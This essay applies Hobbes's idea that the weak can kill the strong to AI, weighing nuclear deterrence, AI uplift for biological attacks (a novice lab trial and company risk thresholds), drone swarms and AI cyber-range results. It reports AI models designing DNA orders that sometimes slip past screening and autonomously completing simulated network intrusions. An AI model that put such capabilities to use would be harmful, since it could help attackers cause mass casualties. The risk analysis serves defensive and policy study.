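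North Korea is the best example of a weak state that has become dangerous to a strong one. It is one of the poorest countries in the world, but it has tested both nuclear weapons and missiles with enough range to reach the American mainland. *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (Hoell, 2026) describes a rapid build-up of its nuclear forces. If those missiles work as intended, North Korea could kill a very large number of Americans, although it could not destroy the United States as a state or survive American retaliation. Gallois imagined something close to this for Switzerland.

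But North Korea's weapons may also help it attack others. Hoell quotes a warning by Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi that China and North Korea may use nuclear weapons as a shield while they attack neighbours that have none. Such an attack would depend on the division into two classes that Gallois described, and the victim would be a state like South Korea, whose protection depends on an American promise. Hoell reports that South Koreans have debated building their own bomb because they fear the United States could abandon them.

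Nuclear states have also fought one another on a limited scale, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025. Gallois wrote that open combat between fully armed nuclear powers seemed impossible, but he meant wars that threaten a state's vital interests, and these clashes stopped well short of that. The period before a state acquires the bomb may be more dangerous. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. In both cases, stronger states attacked before a possible enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is anticipation as Hobbes described it.

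No non-state group is known to have a nuclear weapon, though some have tried to get one. Rolf reports that in August 2001 Osama bin Laden met Pakistani nuclear scientists and asked for help in building one. A state could also secretly give a bomb to a group that nobody can deter, which would expose the strongest state in the world to some of its weakest enemies. Rolf compares this danger to Hobbes's secret machination. A quarter of a century later, there is no public evidence that any state has given such a group a bomb.

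### Four conditions that made deterrence possible

Nuclear weapons made a few states vulnerable to one another without starting a war of all against all. Second-strike weapons, which can survive an attack and hit back, explain part of this. They could not have had this effect unless four other conditions had also held, at least roughly. Each can be checked for any newer weapon:

- **Few possessors.** How many actors have the weapon, or could soon get it?
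- **Known addresses.** Can the victim find out who attacked, and does the attacker have something that the victim can strike?
- **Rulers who want to survive.** Do those who control the weapon value their lives and their power more than the harm they could do?
- **Materials that are hard to make.** Does building the weapon require something scarce, expensive or difficult to hide?

The number of nuclear-armed states matters because any two of them may quarrel or misread a warning. Nine states form 36 pairs, whereas the 193 members of the United Nations would form 18,528. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a nuclear war. The yearly risk would be about 0.4 per cent with nine nuclear-armed states and about 84 per cent with 193. The second figure is too high as a forecast, since most pairs of states have nothing to fight about, but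 it shows how a risk that is tolerable among a few states can become intolerable among many.

Deterrence also requires an attacker who can be identified and punished. A missile normally comes from a country with cities and a government, and its flight path helps to identify that country. A smuggled bomb might not come from a country, or might not reveal which one. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, whom Rolf cites, doubt that a state could pass nuclear weapons to Islamic fundamentalists undetected, and argue that even a slight suspicion would bring a massive American response. Stephen Rosen answers that suspicion becomes harder to act on as the number of possible suppliers grows. If he is right, this second condition depends partly on the first.

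Hobbes's argument for peace depends on people wanting to survive, and it treats those who do not fear death as exceptions. A ruler usually has a life, a family and a government to lose. Rolf argues that suicidal groups without a territory are different, because they welcome death and have no country to retaliate against. When only a few rulers have the weapon, such exceptions may never get control of it, but it would be surprising if none did among many thousands of possessors.

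The last condition supports the others. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised plants, large sums of money and usually many years. Few actors other than states can do this, and foreign governments have a good chance of noticing the attempt. The barrier is not perfect. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, set up a network that smuggled nuclear equipment and sold it to governments, but they still had to build and run the plants. In Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, discussed later with his vulnerable world hypothesis, this barrier never existed.

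## How could AI give weak actors the power to kill strong ones?

Nuclear weapons gave a few states the power to kill millions of people, but individuals and small groups could not get them. Several writers now argue that AI could give such people a comparable power. The strongest version of the claim is that AI will let people kill well-protected targets they could never have threatened before, and that those targets will not be able to use AI to make themselves safe again.

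The first part is a claim about uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's or group's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they had before. A fair test compares a weak actor's chance of killing a particular target with and without AI, after the target has had time to improve its defences. The difference also has to matter to the target. If AI raised someone's chance of killing a president from one in a billion to one in a million, the uplift would be a thousandfold, but the president could still ignore that person. Hoekstra's example of Alpha suggests that the risk is large enough when the combined risk from all the attacks a strong actor can expect gives that actor a reason to seek terms with weaker ones.

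### Advice for plotters and substitutes for allies

Hobbes wrote that the weak could kill the strong by secret machination or by confederacy with others, and AI could help with both. A plotter needs to know the target's weak points and have a plan that will work. In the past he might have had to ask an expert, who could refuse or go to the police. An AI model might give the same advice more discreetly, although a company that runs the model on its own computers can watch for such requests and block them. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

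The footman in Hoekstra's example could poison the king without expert advice because he carried the king's food. AI cannot give a stranger that access. Its advice therefore matters most for weapons that can reach a target without such access, which is probably why the debate focuses on pathogens, hacking and drones.

A confederacy is hard to form and keep together, because each ally needs a reason to join and may later quarrel with the others or betray the plan. AI could replace some allies by doing research, writing software or steering vehicles. A little extra help matters most in fights between small groups. Hobbes writes in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that "small additions on the one side or the other" encourage attack in such cases. If AI does the work of ten people, a band of three has the strength of thirteen and may defeat a rival band of ten.

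Hobbes judges whether a state has enough members by "comparison with the enemy we fear". A state large enough to deter every armed gang today might therefore be too small if AI gave each gang the equivalent of ten thousand workers. Hobbes also warns that people who follow their own separate judgements "do not help, but hinder one another", and that "a very few that agree together" can easily subdue them. Copies of one AI system might coordinate better than human allies do if they all followed one person's instructions, but their developers cannot guarantee that they would.

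Tyrrell's objection that the strong can also find allies is especially serious here, because AI labour is for sale and a government can buy far more of it than a gang can. The weak would gain from this route mainly where a modest amount of labour is enough, or where the strong are slow to adopt AI. The secret route looks more promising for them, since an attacker who needs only one gap in the defences does not have to match the defender's full strength.

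### Amodei on ability and motive

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. His main concern about attacks by individuals and small groups is that AI could give them expert advice. He starts from a point the computer scientist Bill Joy made a quarter of a century earlier, that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

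Amodei argues that the ability and the motive to kill many people seldom go together. Someone who can release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and so has reasons not to do it. A disturbed loner who wants to do so usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI could supply the missing ability by guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone with a faulty computer.

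A commentary from the University of Virginia, *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), puts more weight on practical difficulty. It attributes the rarity of catastrophic biological misuse to the expertise required, "operational friction" and tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can rarely write down. A model that only recited facts would leave most of these obstacles in place, so the commentary's concern is models that can coach someone through the messy parts of the work.

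An example with invented numbers suggests that Amodei's argument depends little on the link between ability and restraint. Suppose that a country has 100 million adults, that 1 in 100,000 of them wants to kill as many people as possible, and that 1 in 10,000 has the necessary skill. If motive and skill were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. If skilled people were ten times less likely than others to have the motive, it would be about 0.01. If AI gave everyone the skill, the number would rise to 1,000. Breaking the link accounts for only a factor of ten in this 100,000-fold increase, and the remaining factor of 10,000 comes from giving everyone a rare skill. AI would therefore add almost as many dangerous people even if experts were no more peaceful than anyone else.

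Amodei accepts that some skilled people do become killers. His examples are Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who mailed bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks; and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He notes that none of them used a contagious agent, which he attributes to a lack of ability. That may be right for the cult but is less convincing for Ivins. The first anthrax letters told their recipients to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

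Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use a weapon may not do so. A disturbed person may lack the patience for months of work, and may not want a weapon that could infect him and can't be aimed at the people he hates. Amodei replies that ideological terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and that the motive "only has to materialize once". He would still bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible.

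This reply shifts the argument from loners to organised groups, and AI may make less difference to groups. A patient group with money can already recruit people with scientific training, as Aum Shinrikyo did. AI would help loners most, but they are the least likely to finish a long project. The argument is therefore strongest for people between these two cases, such as a few committed extremists with no scientist among them, or if future AI systems require little patience from the user.

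The attackers Amodei describes also differ from Hobbes's weak man in their motives. The weak man joins a plot because the strong man threatens him, and he would give it up if a common authority could keep him safe. Someone who kills out of malice or for a cause has less reason to accept that bargain. AI could therefore make the strong vulnerable to people whom an offer of safety would not stop.

### Counting the killers

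In Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney calls the growth of human capabilities through technology "bounding power", because it sometimes comes in sudden leaps. He argues that scholars of international relations should make its implications a central subject, and he calls one possible result "omniviolence". Phil Torres, a scholar of global catastrophic risks, explains omniviolence in Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019) as a condition in which criminals can attack anyone, anywhere and on a large scale. It is measured by the ratio of killers to killed, which falls as weapons allow fewer people to kill more people.

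Torres applies the ratio to a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which tiny armed drones find their own targets. Russell estimates that one large truck could hold about three million drones, so three trucks could bring some ten million to New York City, and only 5 or 10 per cent would have to reach a target. Millions of guns, he points out, are useless without a million soldiers, whereas "three guys" could write the drones' program and launch the attack. If 10 per cent of the drones each killed one person, three people would have killed a million, a ratio of 3 to 1,000,000. At 5 per cent, the ratio would be 6 to 1,000,000.

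In this scenario AI replaces confederates on an enormous scale, giving a band of three ten million weapons that aim themselves. But the ratio leaves out most of the people whose work the attack requires. It counts only the three programmers, who would have to drive all three trucks themselves. If someone had to handle each drone for only ten seconds while loading it, ten million drones would take about 28,000 hours, or roughly 170 people working full time for a month. If another thousand people worked in the factories, the ratio would be about 1,170 to 1,000,000, nearly 400 times Torres's figure. The drones would also cost $100 million, even at $10 apiece.

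Which count is right depends on its purpose. Most factory workers would not know what the drones were for, so they would not be killers in the ordinary sense and could not betray the plan. The three conspirators are therefore the better count for judging whether the plot could stay secret. But a group that can pay for ten million weapons, and order that many without anyone asking questions, is hardly weak. To judge whether weak actors could kill strong ones, we have to count everything they would need to command, including the money and the factory workers.

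The same problem arises with the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Twelve men flew in the aircraft, and perhaps 100,000 people died. But the project that built the bomb employed more than 100,000 people at its height, and if they count as well, the ratio of people involved to people killed is about one to one.

Nautilus presents the drone ratio as unprecedented, which is doubtful, since the crew of one nuclear missile submarine could kill millions. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) describes a similar idea from the Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry, who calls weapons "out-of-ratio" when they let a very small number of people annihilate a very large number. She worries that the population then has no part in authorising an attack. Amodei similarly fears that one person or a handful in a government could operate a drone army without anyone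 else's cooperation. A low ratio can therefore empower a ruler as easily as a gang. It would be new for people without a state behind them to achieve such a ratio.

Torres infers from the falling ratio a trend towards Hobbes's war of all against all, because states can no longer protect their citizens or settle their disputes if anyone can attack anyone else. Torres admits that technology may empower people less than expected, or that defence may stay ahead of offence. Moreover, the million deaths in the scenario would be about 0.3 per cent of the American population, an appalling loss that the government would almost certainly survive. Torres's conclusion requires attacks frequent enough to make the government's protection worthless.

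### An attack as a chain of stages

A simple model helps show how much AI would change an attacker's chances. An attack has several stages, and failure at any of them ends it. If *p*₁ is the chance of making a workable plan, *p*₂ the chance of obtaining the weapon given a plan, and *p*₃ the chance of getting the weapon to the target, the chance of success is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃.

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3. The attack then has a 0.003 chance of success. If AI raises the chance of making a workable plan from 0.05 to 0.5, the chance of success rises tenfold to 0.03, although the attack still fails 97% of the time. If the defender then halves the chance of delivery to 0.15, the chance of success falls to 0.015, which is still five times as high as before AI.

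These are the chances for one attempt. With ten independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3 per cent before AI, 26 per cent with AI and 14 per cent after the defender responds. AI might also increase the number of attempts by making people think they could succeed.

In this model, a tenfold improvement at any one stage raises the total chance of success tenfold, but this may make little practical difference if another stage is very likely to fail. If the chance of delivery were 1 in 10,000, the same AI help with planning would raise the total only from one in a million to one in 100,000. Help also makes little difference at a stage that is already easy, since raising its chance of success from 0.8 to 1 increases the total by only a quarter.

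The chance of passing each stage depends on the person's skill. People who can make a plan without AI are mostly skilled, and their skill also helps them obtain the weapon. AI may get many unskilled people through the planning stage who then fail at the next one. If their chance of obtaining the weapon is 0.02 instead of 0.2, their overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.003, the same as without AI. A test that measures only planning would not detect this.

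The model's estimate can also be too low, because an attacker can sometimes try again after failing. If an attacker can make five attempts to obtain the weapon, each with a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Amodei's comparison with technical support is relevant here, because an AI that could explain why an attempt failed might make the next one more likely to work. But every attempt also takes time and money, and gives the police another chance to notice.

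### Questions to ask about each weapon

Biological, cyber and drone attacks have different bottlenecks, so each needs its own answers to three questions:

- Who gains lethal reach: an individual, a group or a small state?
- Which target comes within reach?
- Do the strong remain exposed once they have used AI to defend themselves?

AI may add less to a small state's abilities than to an individual's, because the state already has scientists and soldiers. The state is also easier to deter, since an individual may have no territory to lose.

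A weak actor might try to kill a guarded leader or a large part of a population, or to destroy a state's ability to function or its independence. Being able to do one of these does not mean being able to do the others. A weapon that worked only against unprotected people would make life more dangerous without making the strong any more vulnerable.

The hardest of the three questions is whether the strong remain exposed, because they will have AI too, and probably more of it. Amodei himself suggests that large, established actors using AI to seize power are substantially more worrying than individuals and small groups using it. If one country alone controlled the most powerful AI, he thinks it would outsmart the others at every turn, as in a war between humans and mice. Weak actors might then be able to kill one another but not threaten the strongest state, which would have no reason of its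 own to accept a common power.

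## Can AI help a small group carry out a mass-casualty biological attack?

Before Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, it tried to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons. The attempts failed even though the cult had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. Whether AI would help a similar group today depends largely on what the cult lacked.

### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

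Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme as the most extensive yet discovered outside a state. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons. Its attacks that year went unnoticed and harmed nobody. A release in 1993 led residents to complain of a smell but again injured no one.

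The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll of the 1995 subway attack at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Another victim died in 2020, bringing the number of deaths to 14, the figure Amodei gives.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the main study of the programme, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that his team interviewed key members of the cult at length, including some on death row. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programmes when he presented the study, saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe but growing bacteria takes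 "a hands-on feel".

NTI points out that there are very few other cases to compare this one with. A differently run group with the same money might have succeeded. Bleek also finds that repeated failure did not deter the cult. It could keep trying partly because its failed attacks went unnoticed, so the police had no warning. An adviser that could explain each failure would have been valuable to the cult, which was patient and rich but lacked skill.

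### The argument from tacit knowledge

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is a form of tacit knowledge, or skill that comes from practice. A baker can't learn from a recipe book how to tell by touch when dough is ready. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory work depends on muscle memory and sense memory, which people usually acquire from a mentor.

Sonia Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argues that this kind of knowledge is the main barrier. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she examined past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and concluded that a programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on how people organise the work and learn from one another. On this account, AI would mainly supply information, which was never the hardest part.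 A summary of her views by George Mason University (2024) adds that AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that require new expertise.

An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs supports her with a history of false alarms. Since the 1980s, people have warned that each new technique, from DNA synthesis to gene editing and now AI, would let untrained people build biological weapons. But the main obstacles have remained tacit knowledge, the difficulty of combining many kinds of work, and organisation.

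Earlier false alarms are a good reason to doubt the current one, but unlike earlier techniques such as gene-editing kits, an AI model can answer questions and suggest from a photograph why an experiment failed. The state programmes may also have set themselves a harder task than a terrorist group would, because an army wants a weapon that works reliably and survives storage, while a group might be satisfied with one that worked once.

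In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange argues that the tacit-knowledge barrier is ending. He also describes how AI designed new viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of these viruses worked better than the best natural ones. This shows impressive design ability but is weak evidence of what a beginner could do in a laboratory. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a middle position, that AI might not transform the danger but could gradually weaken the barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

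### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One way to test these claims is to give beginners a laboratory and see how far they get with and without AI. The largest published trial of this kind is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were off.

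From June to August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with harmless material, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

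The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three times in four.

The other results tend to favour the AI group. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, with the clearest gap in growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), which it also achieved about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical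 task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no uplift, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a substantial benefit.

Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the three central tasks together by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the tasks were independent and AI multiplied the chance of completing each by 1.42, the chance of completing all three would rise almost threefold. The tasks may not have been independent, since a careful and persistent person is likely to do well at all of them.

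Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits the view that manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The AI group had a lower opinion of the models in the eighth week than in the second. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made errors in work on genetic sequences, and novices could not easily spot them. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

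The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those with only the internet taught themselves within eight weeks. This counts against Ouagrham-Gormley, since some tacit knowledge is apparently easier to acquire alone than experts believe.

### What the trial can show about models in 2026

Hong and colleagues' trial had too few successes to reliably detect a moderate effect. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, several times what they observed. At the observed rate, they calculate, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold uplift for novices using the models of mid-2025, but poor evidence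 against a twofold one.

The participants' work was in some ways easier than a real attacker's would be. They had a laboratory and materials, did not have to hide, and did not have to join their separate tasks into one project. But they could not study the tasks outside the sessions, and they had eight weeks, when a determined group might take years. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models used in the trial are also more than a year old, and the newest ones may make fewer of the errors that misled the novices.

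No published trial has repeated the experiment in a physical laboratory with models released in 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes how the evidence from paper and computer exercises has changed. In two early studies, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, AI gave no statistically significant help with planning. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

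The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, contains a more recent but much weaker test. Novices wrote plans with help from either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. This is a sensible comparison for deciding whether releasing Beam would add to the danger. But the study was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection reports that its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

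Automation could eventually matter more than better advice. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI models match or exceed human experts on a set of tasks that combine biology with software. In one test in a real laboratory, an AI model wrote and ran instructions that made a robot successfully assemble DNA. Such a robot would reduce the manual skill a person needs, but he would still have to get access to one, and its owner might ask what he was making.

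### What AI companies have concluded about their own models

In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm with known threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was adding safeguards as a precaution. It has continued to test later models for such abilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* describes targeted tests in which people tried to get dangerous biological help from the model.

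Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons, defined in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the restricted and public versions of one model:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
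- **CB-2** concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare human experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it says nobody can be fully confident either way. The people CB-1 describes are much like the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial. The classification doesn't contradict the trial's result, because Anthropic applies its safeguards unless it can rule the danger out, while researchers report an effect only if the evidence for it is strong. Anthropic also relies on tests whose connection to laboratory work is doubtful. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology questions, on which experts averaged 0.221. But Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong results on the same test, and those models gave novices little help in the laboratory.

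Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence for concern came from a defensive exercise on a crop disease. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect the crop. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs. The judges estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

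The exercise was small. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so the result does not show that generalists were better. The result would be surprising if specialist knowledge still gave a large advantage. But every pair used Mythos 5, so without unaided pairs for comparison, the exercise could not show that AI had removed that advantage. The time saved is also only the judges' estimate.

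The evidence on the other side came from tests of attack planning, in which teams without specialist knowledge reported moderate to high uplift at most stages but the least help with obtaining and producing a weapon. Every plan had critical gaps. Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas, made overcomplicated plans, and sometimes continued with a plan after detecting a flaw in it. Anthropic could not check whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

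Anthropic worries more about strong teams. It believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers and could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons. It also thinks that a sophisticated state that made a determined effort would have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing it. Although a state with its own laboratories is not Hobbes's weakest man, AI could narrow the gap between a great power and a small state that has money and competent scientists but none of the world's few leading specialists.

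Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reached the same two conclusions. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, an update to Mythos 5, and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5 below CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for new weapons between the June and September judgements, so they may not rest on exactly the same test.

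*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. However, the outside reviewers object that the judgement relies heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also estimate that human participants in one comparison had two to ten times the resources of the AI, which may have made the AI look weaker than it is. They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) may partly answer this objection, since it lists Frontier Design, which ran the crop-disease exercise, among the outside groups that tested the newer model. But the announcement does not specify what these groups tested for biological risk.

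### Screening, detection and vaccines

Defenders can interfere at several points, beginning with the AI. Companies can block dangerous questions, but broad blocks also stop legitimate research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Such blocks do not work on open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones. The later discussion of whether AI protects the strong covers the size of that gap.

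Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. These checks work even against an attacker with perfect advice, since he still needs the material. But screening is voluntary in many countries, and an attacker can look for the least careful supplier. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from the same year that calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Records would also help investigators find the buyer after an attack. Anthropic's tests suggest that AI models can sometimes design orders that get past some forms of screening, though not reliably, so screening methods will also have to improve.

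When a contagious agent is released, early detection matters because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, a hospital or sewage-testing programme that raises the alarm 20 days earlier does so four doublings sooner, when there are a sixteenth as many cases. Officials can then trace and isolate a much larger share of them.

Vaccines take longer. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and several governments have since adopted a target of 100 days. Even 100 days would allow 20 doublings in the example above, enough for one case to become a million. A vaccine can therefore stop such an epidemic only if something else slows it first. If each infected person would normally infect three others, masks, clean air and isolation have to prevent more than two-thirds of those infections for the epidemic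 to shrink.

AI could help with much of the defence against such an attack, for instance by spotting unusual illness in hospital records or designing vaccines. But tests, factories and stockpiles cost money, so rich countries will probably be better protected than poor ones.

### Does contagion give the weak power over the strong?

If AI did let a small group start a deadly epidemic, contagion would overcome the lack of access that protects most guarded people from strangers. The attacker wouldn't have to recruit the king's footman, who may catch the disease in town and unknowingly bring it to work. Spinoza's guards may infect one another when they change shifts.

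However, the attacker can't control who a contagious disease infects. It would spread to his own family and supporters, and to uninvolved countries. Poor countries might suffer more than his enemy, since they have fewer hospitals and usually wait longer for vaccines. A group that attacked a great power on behalf of the poor would probably kill more of the poor. Agents that don't spread between people are closer to the poison in Hobbes's "secret machination", because an attacker can choose who is exposed. But they kill only people they reach directly, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five.

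Hobbes's step from equal ability to equal hope fails for contagious weapons. His weak man may hope to take the strong man's field, but someone who starts an epidemic he cannot control has no such hope, because he may die of it and will be left with a ruined country if he survives.

A group might still try to profit by threatening an attack, but its threat would be even harder to believe than that of Gallois's Switzerland, which threatened only invaders. To get money or territory, the group would have to convince its victim that it would ruin its own people if refused. A group that cares enough about money or territory to bargain for it is unlikely to do that, and the victim may have nothing to offer a group that would.

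The attacker's position changes if his own side is immune. In 1520, smallpox killed a large part of the population of the Aztec capital, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Many of the Spanish invaders had survived the disease as children, and the next year they took the city with the help of many thousands of local allies. The epidemic, which the Spaniards had not planned, helped a small force defeat a strong state. A modern attacker would need a vaccine, and vaccinating a whole population in secret would be extremely difficult. A few conspirators could protect themselves more easily, but they would still have to live in the society they had wrecked. The most Hobbesian case would be a small state that protected its own people, which would take the sort of well-resourced team that CB-2 covers.

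A disease can also kill many people without destroying a state. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and COVID-19 killed millions a century later, but no major state collapsed because of either. An engineered disease could be worse. Hobbes tolerated anarchy between states because sovereigns keep their subjects safe enough to work and trade, and such a disease would undermine that reason even if governments survived it.

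Most of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence possible are weaker for biological weapons. An outbreak may look natural at first, and its source may never become clear, so the victim may have nobody to punish. A small group may have no territory to lose. The ingredients are less scarce than enriched uranium, and the main obstacle is skill, which AI might supply. If it did, there could be far more possible attackers than the nine governments that have nuclear weapons.

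Hobbes's argument from distrust could then hold without his argument from hope. A great power that can neither deter a biological attack nor keep an epidemic out has reason to fear attackers who would gain nothing from causing one. Conquering its rivals would not make it safe, because the attack may come from a rented laboratory in a friendly country or its own. But it has a reason to want the same rules for DNA suppliers and laboratories everywhere, and to accept those rules itself if other states will not adopt them otherwise. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the risk, and the evidence so far does not show that novices with AI can make a weapon that would start an epidemic.

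## Can AI-assisted hacking let a small actor disable a powerful state?

Breaking into a computer network kills people only if it disables something they depend on, such as a hospital's records system or the electricity supply. The claim that a few hackers with AI could disable a powerful state therefore combines three claims: AI makes it easier to break into networks, intruders can stop a state from carrying out its functions, and people die when those functions stop. The evidence for the first became much stronger during 2026, but the evidence for the other two comes mostly from attacks that did not involve AI.

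### Breaking into a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for them to attack. One range imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

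In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would do this much better than the earlier one by chance nearly one time in five, even if the two were equally good. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, focused on industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

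If an attack is a chain of steps, as described earlier, small improvements at each step matter a great deal when the chain is long. If all 32 steps are equally hard, a model that passes each step 96.3 per cent of the time will finish three attempts in ten, and one that passes each step 98.4 per cent of the time will finish six in ten. The same arithmetic can help defenders. If a new defence blocked the better model at one in ten of the steps it would otherwise pass, its chance of finishing would fall from 60 per cent to about 2 per cent. This calculation leaves out that real steps vary in difficulty and that models can often try again.

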